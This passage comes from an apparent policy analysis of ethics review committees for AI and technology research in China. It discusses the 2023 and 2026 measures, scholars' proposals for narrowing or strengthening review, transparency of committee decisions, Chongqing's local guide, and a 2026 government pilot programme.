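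Zhao would separate general ethics committees from ethics review committees and make the latter compulsory only in sensitive research fields. Authorities would then use the committee's findings and a safety assessment to decide what measures to take. The 2023 measures treat the two kinds of committee as one, under the name 科技伦理（审查）委员会, with "review" in brackets. But they already require a committee only in sensitive areas, as do the 2026 measures. Without a definition of "sensitive", however, a company cannot know whether it needs a committee.

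If reviews are superficial now because committees waste time on harmless projects, a narrow duty should improve them by reducing their number. But if they are superficial because companies choose and pay their own reviewers, reviews of sensitive projects will be just as superficial under a narrow duty, and service centres or outside panels are a more promising remedy.

Song and Meng's 2018 test reached further than Zhao's compulsory committees because it applied whether or not the field was sensitive. The two positions are compatible, since an agency can impose its decisions on people who have no alternative, which justifies checking even fairly routine software, while Zhao is concerned with the burden on research and innovation. The 2018 article also sets a higher standard for openness. Applying that standard to ethics committees would favour publishing their decisions with trade secrets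 removed, so that outsiders could see whether the reviewers had asked hard questions.

Outsiders can currently see very little, because the 2023 measures require committees to disclose their rules and procedures but not their decisions. Zeng and colleagues searched for published review cases, but too early to judge the new rules. Organisations register their committees and listed projects on a government platform, and file a report there by 31 March each year. The government could therefore publish how many projects committees approve, change and refuse. Without such figures, it is difficult to tell how often review is the formality that Zhao describes.

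Local authorities have also set their own rules. Chongqing's science and technology bureau (2024) issued a guide to ethics review, *重庆市科技伦理审查操作规范指引*, which lists the 2021 Ethical Norms among its legal and policy bases. The guide adds a separate AI category to the projects that need review, covering the management, supply and use of AI as well as its development. The bus operator might therefore need a review in Chongqing. The guide also gives the Norms a role in official procedure, which raises Zeng and colleagues' worry about soft law becoming hard regulation, unless a statute allows a city bureau to widen the scope of review in this way.

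In May 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology launched a pilot programme to work out how reviews and service centres should operate. According to Xinhua's *China launches pilot program for AI ethics review, services* (2026), the programme starts in provincial-level regions that already have a national pilot zone for AI. Companies elsewhere have the same duties under the measures, but small companies without a committee may have trouble finding a centre to review their projects.
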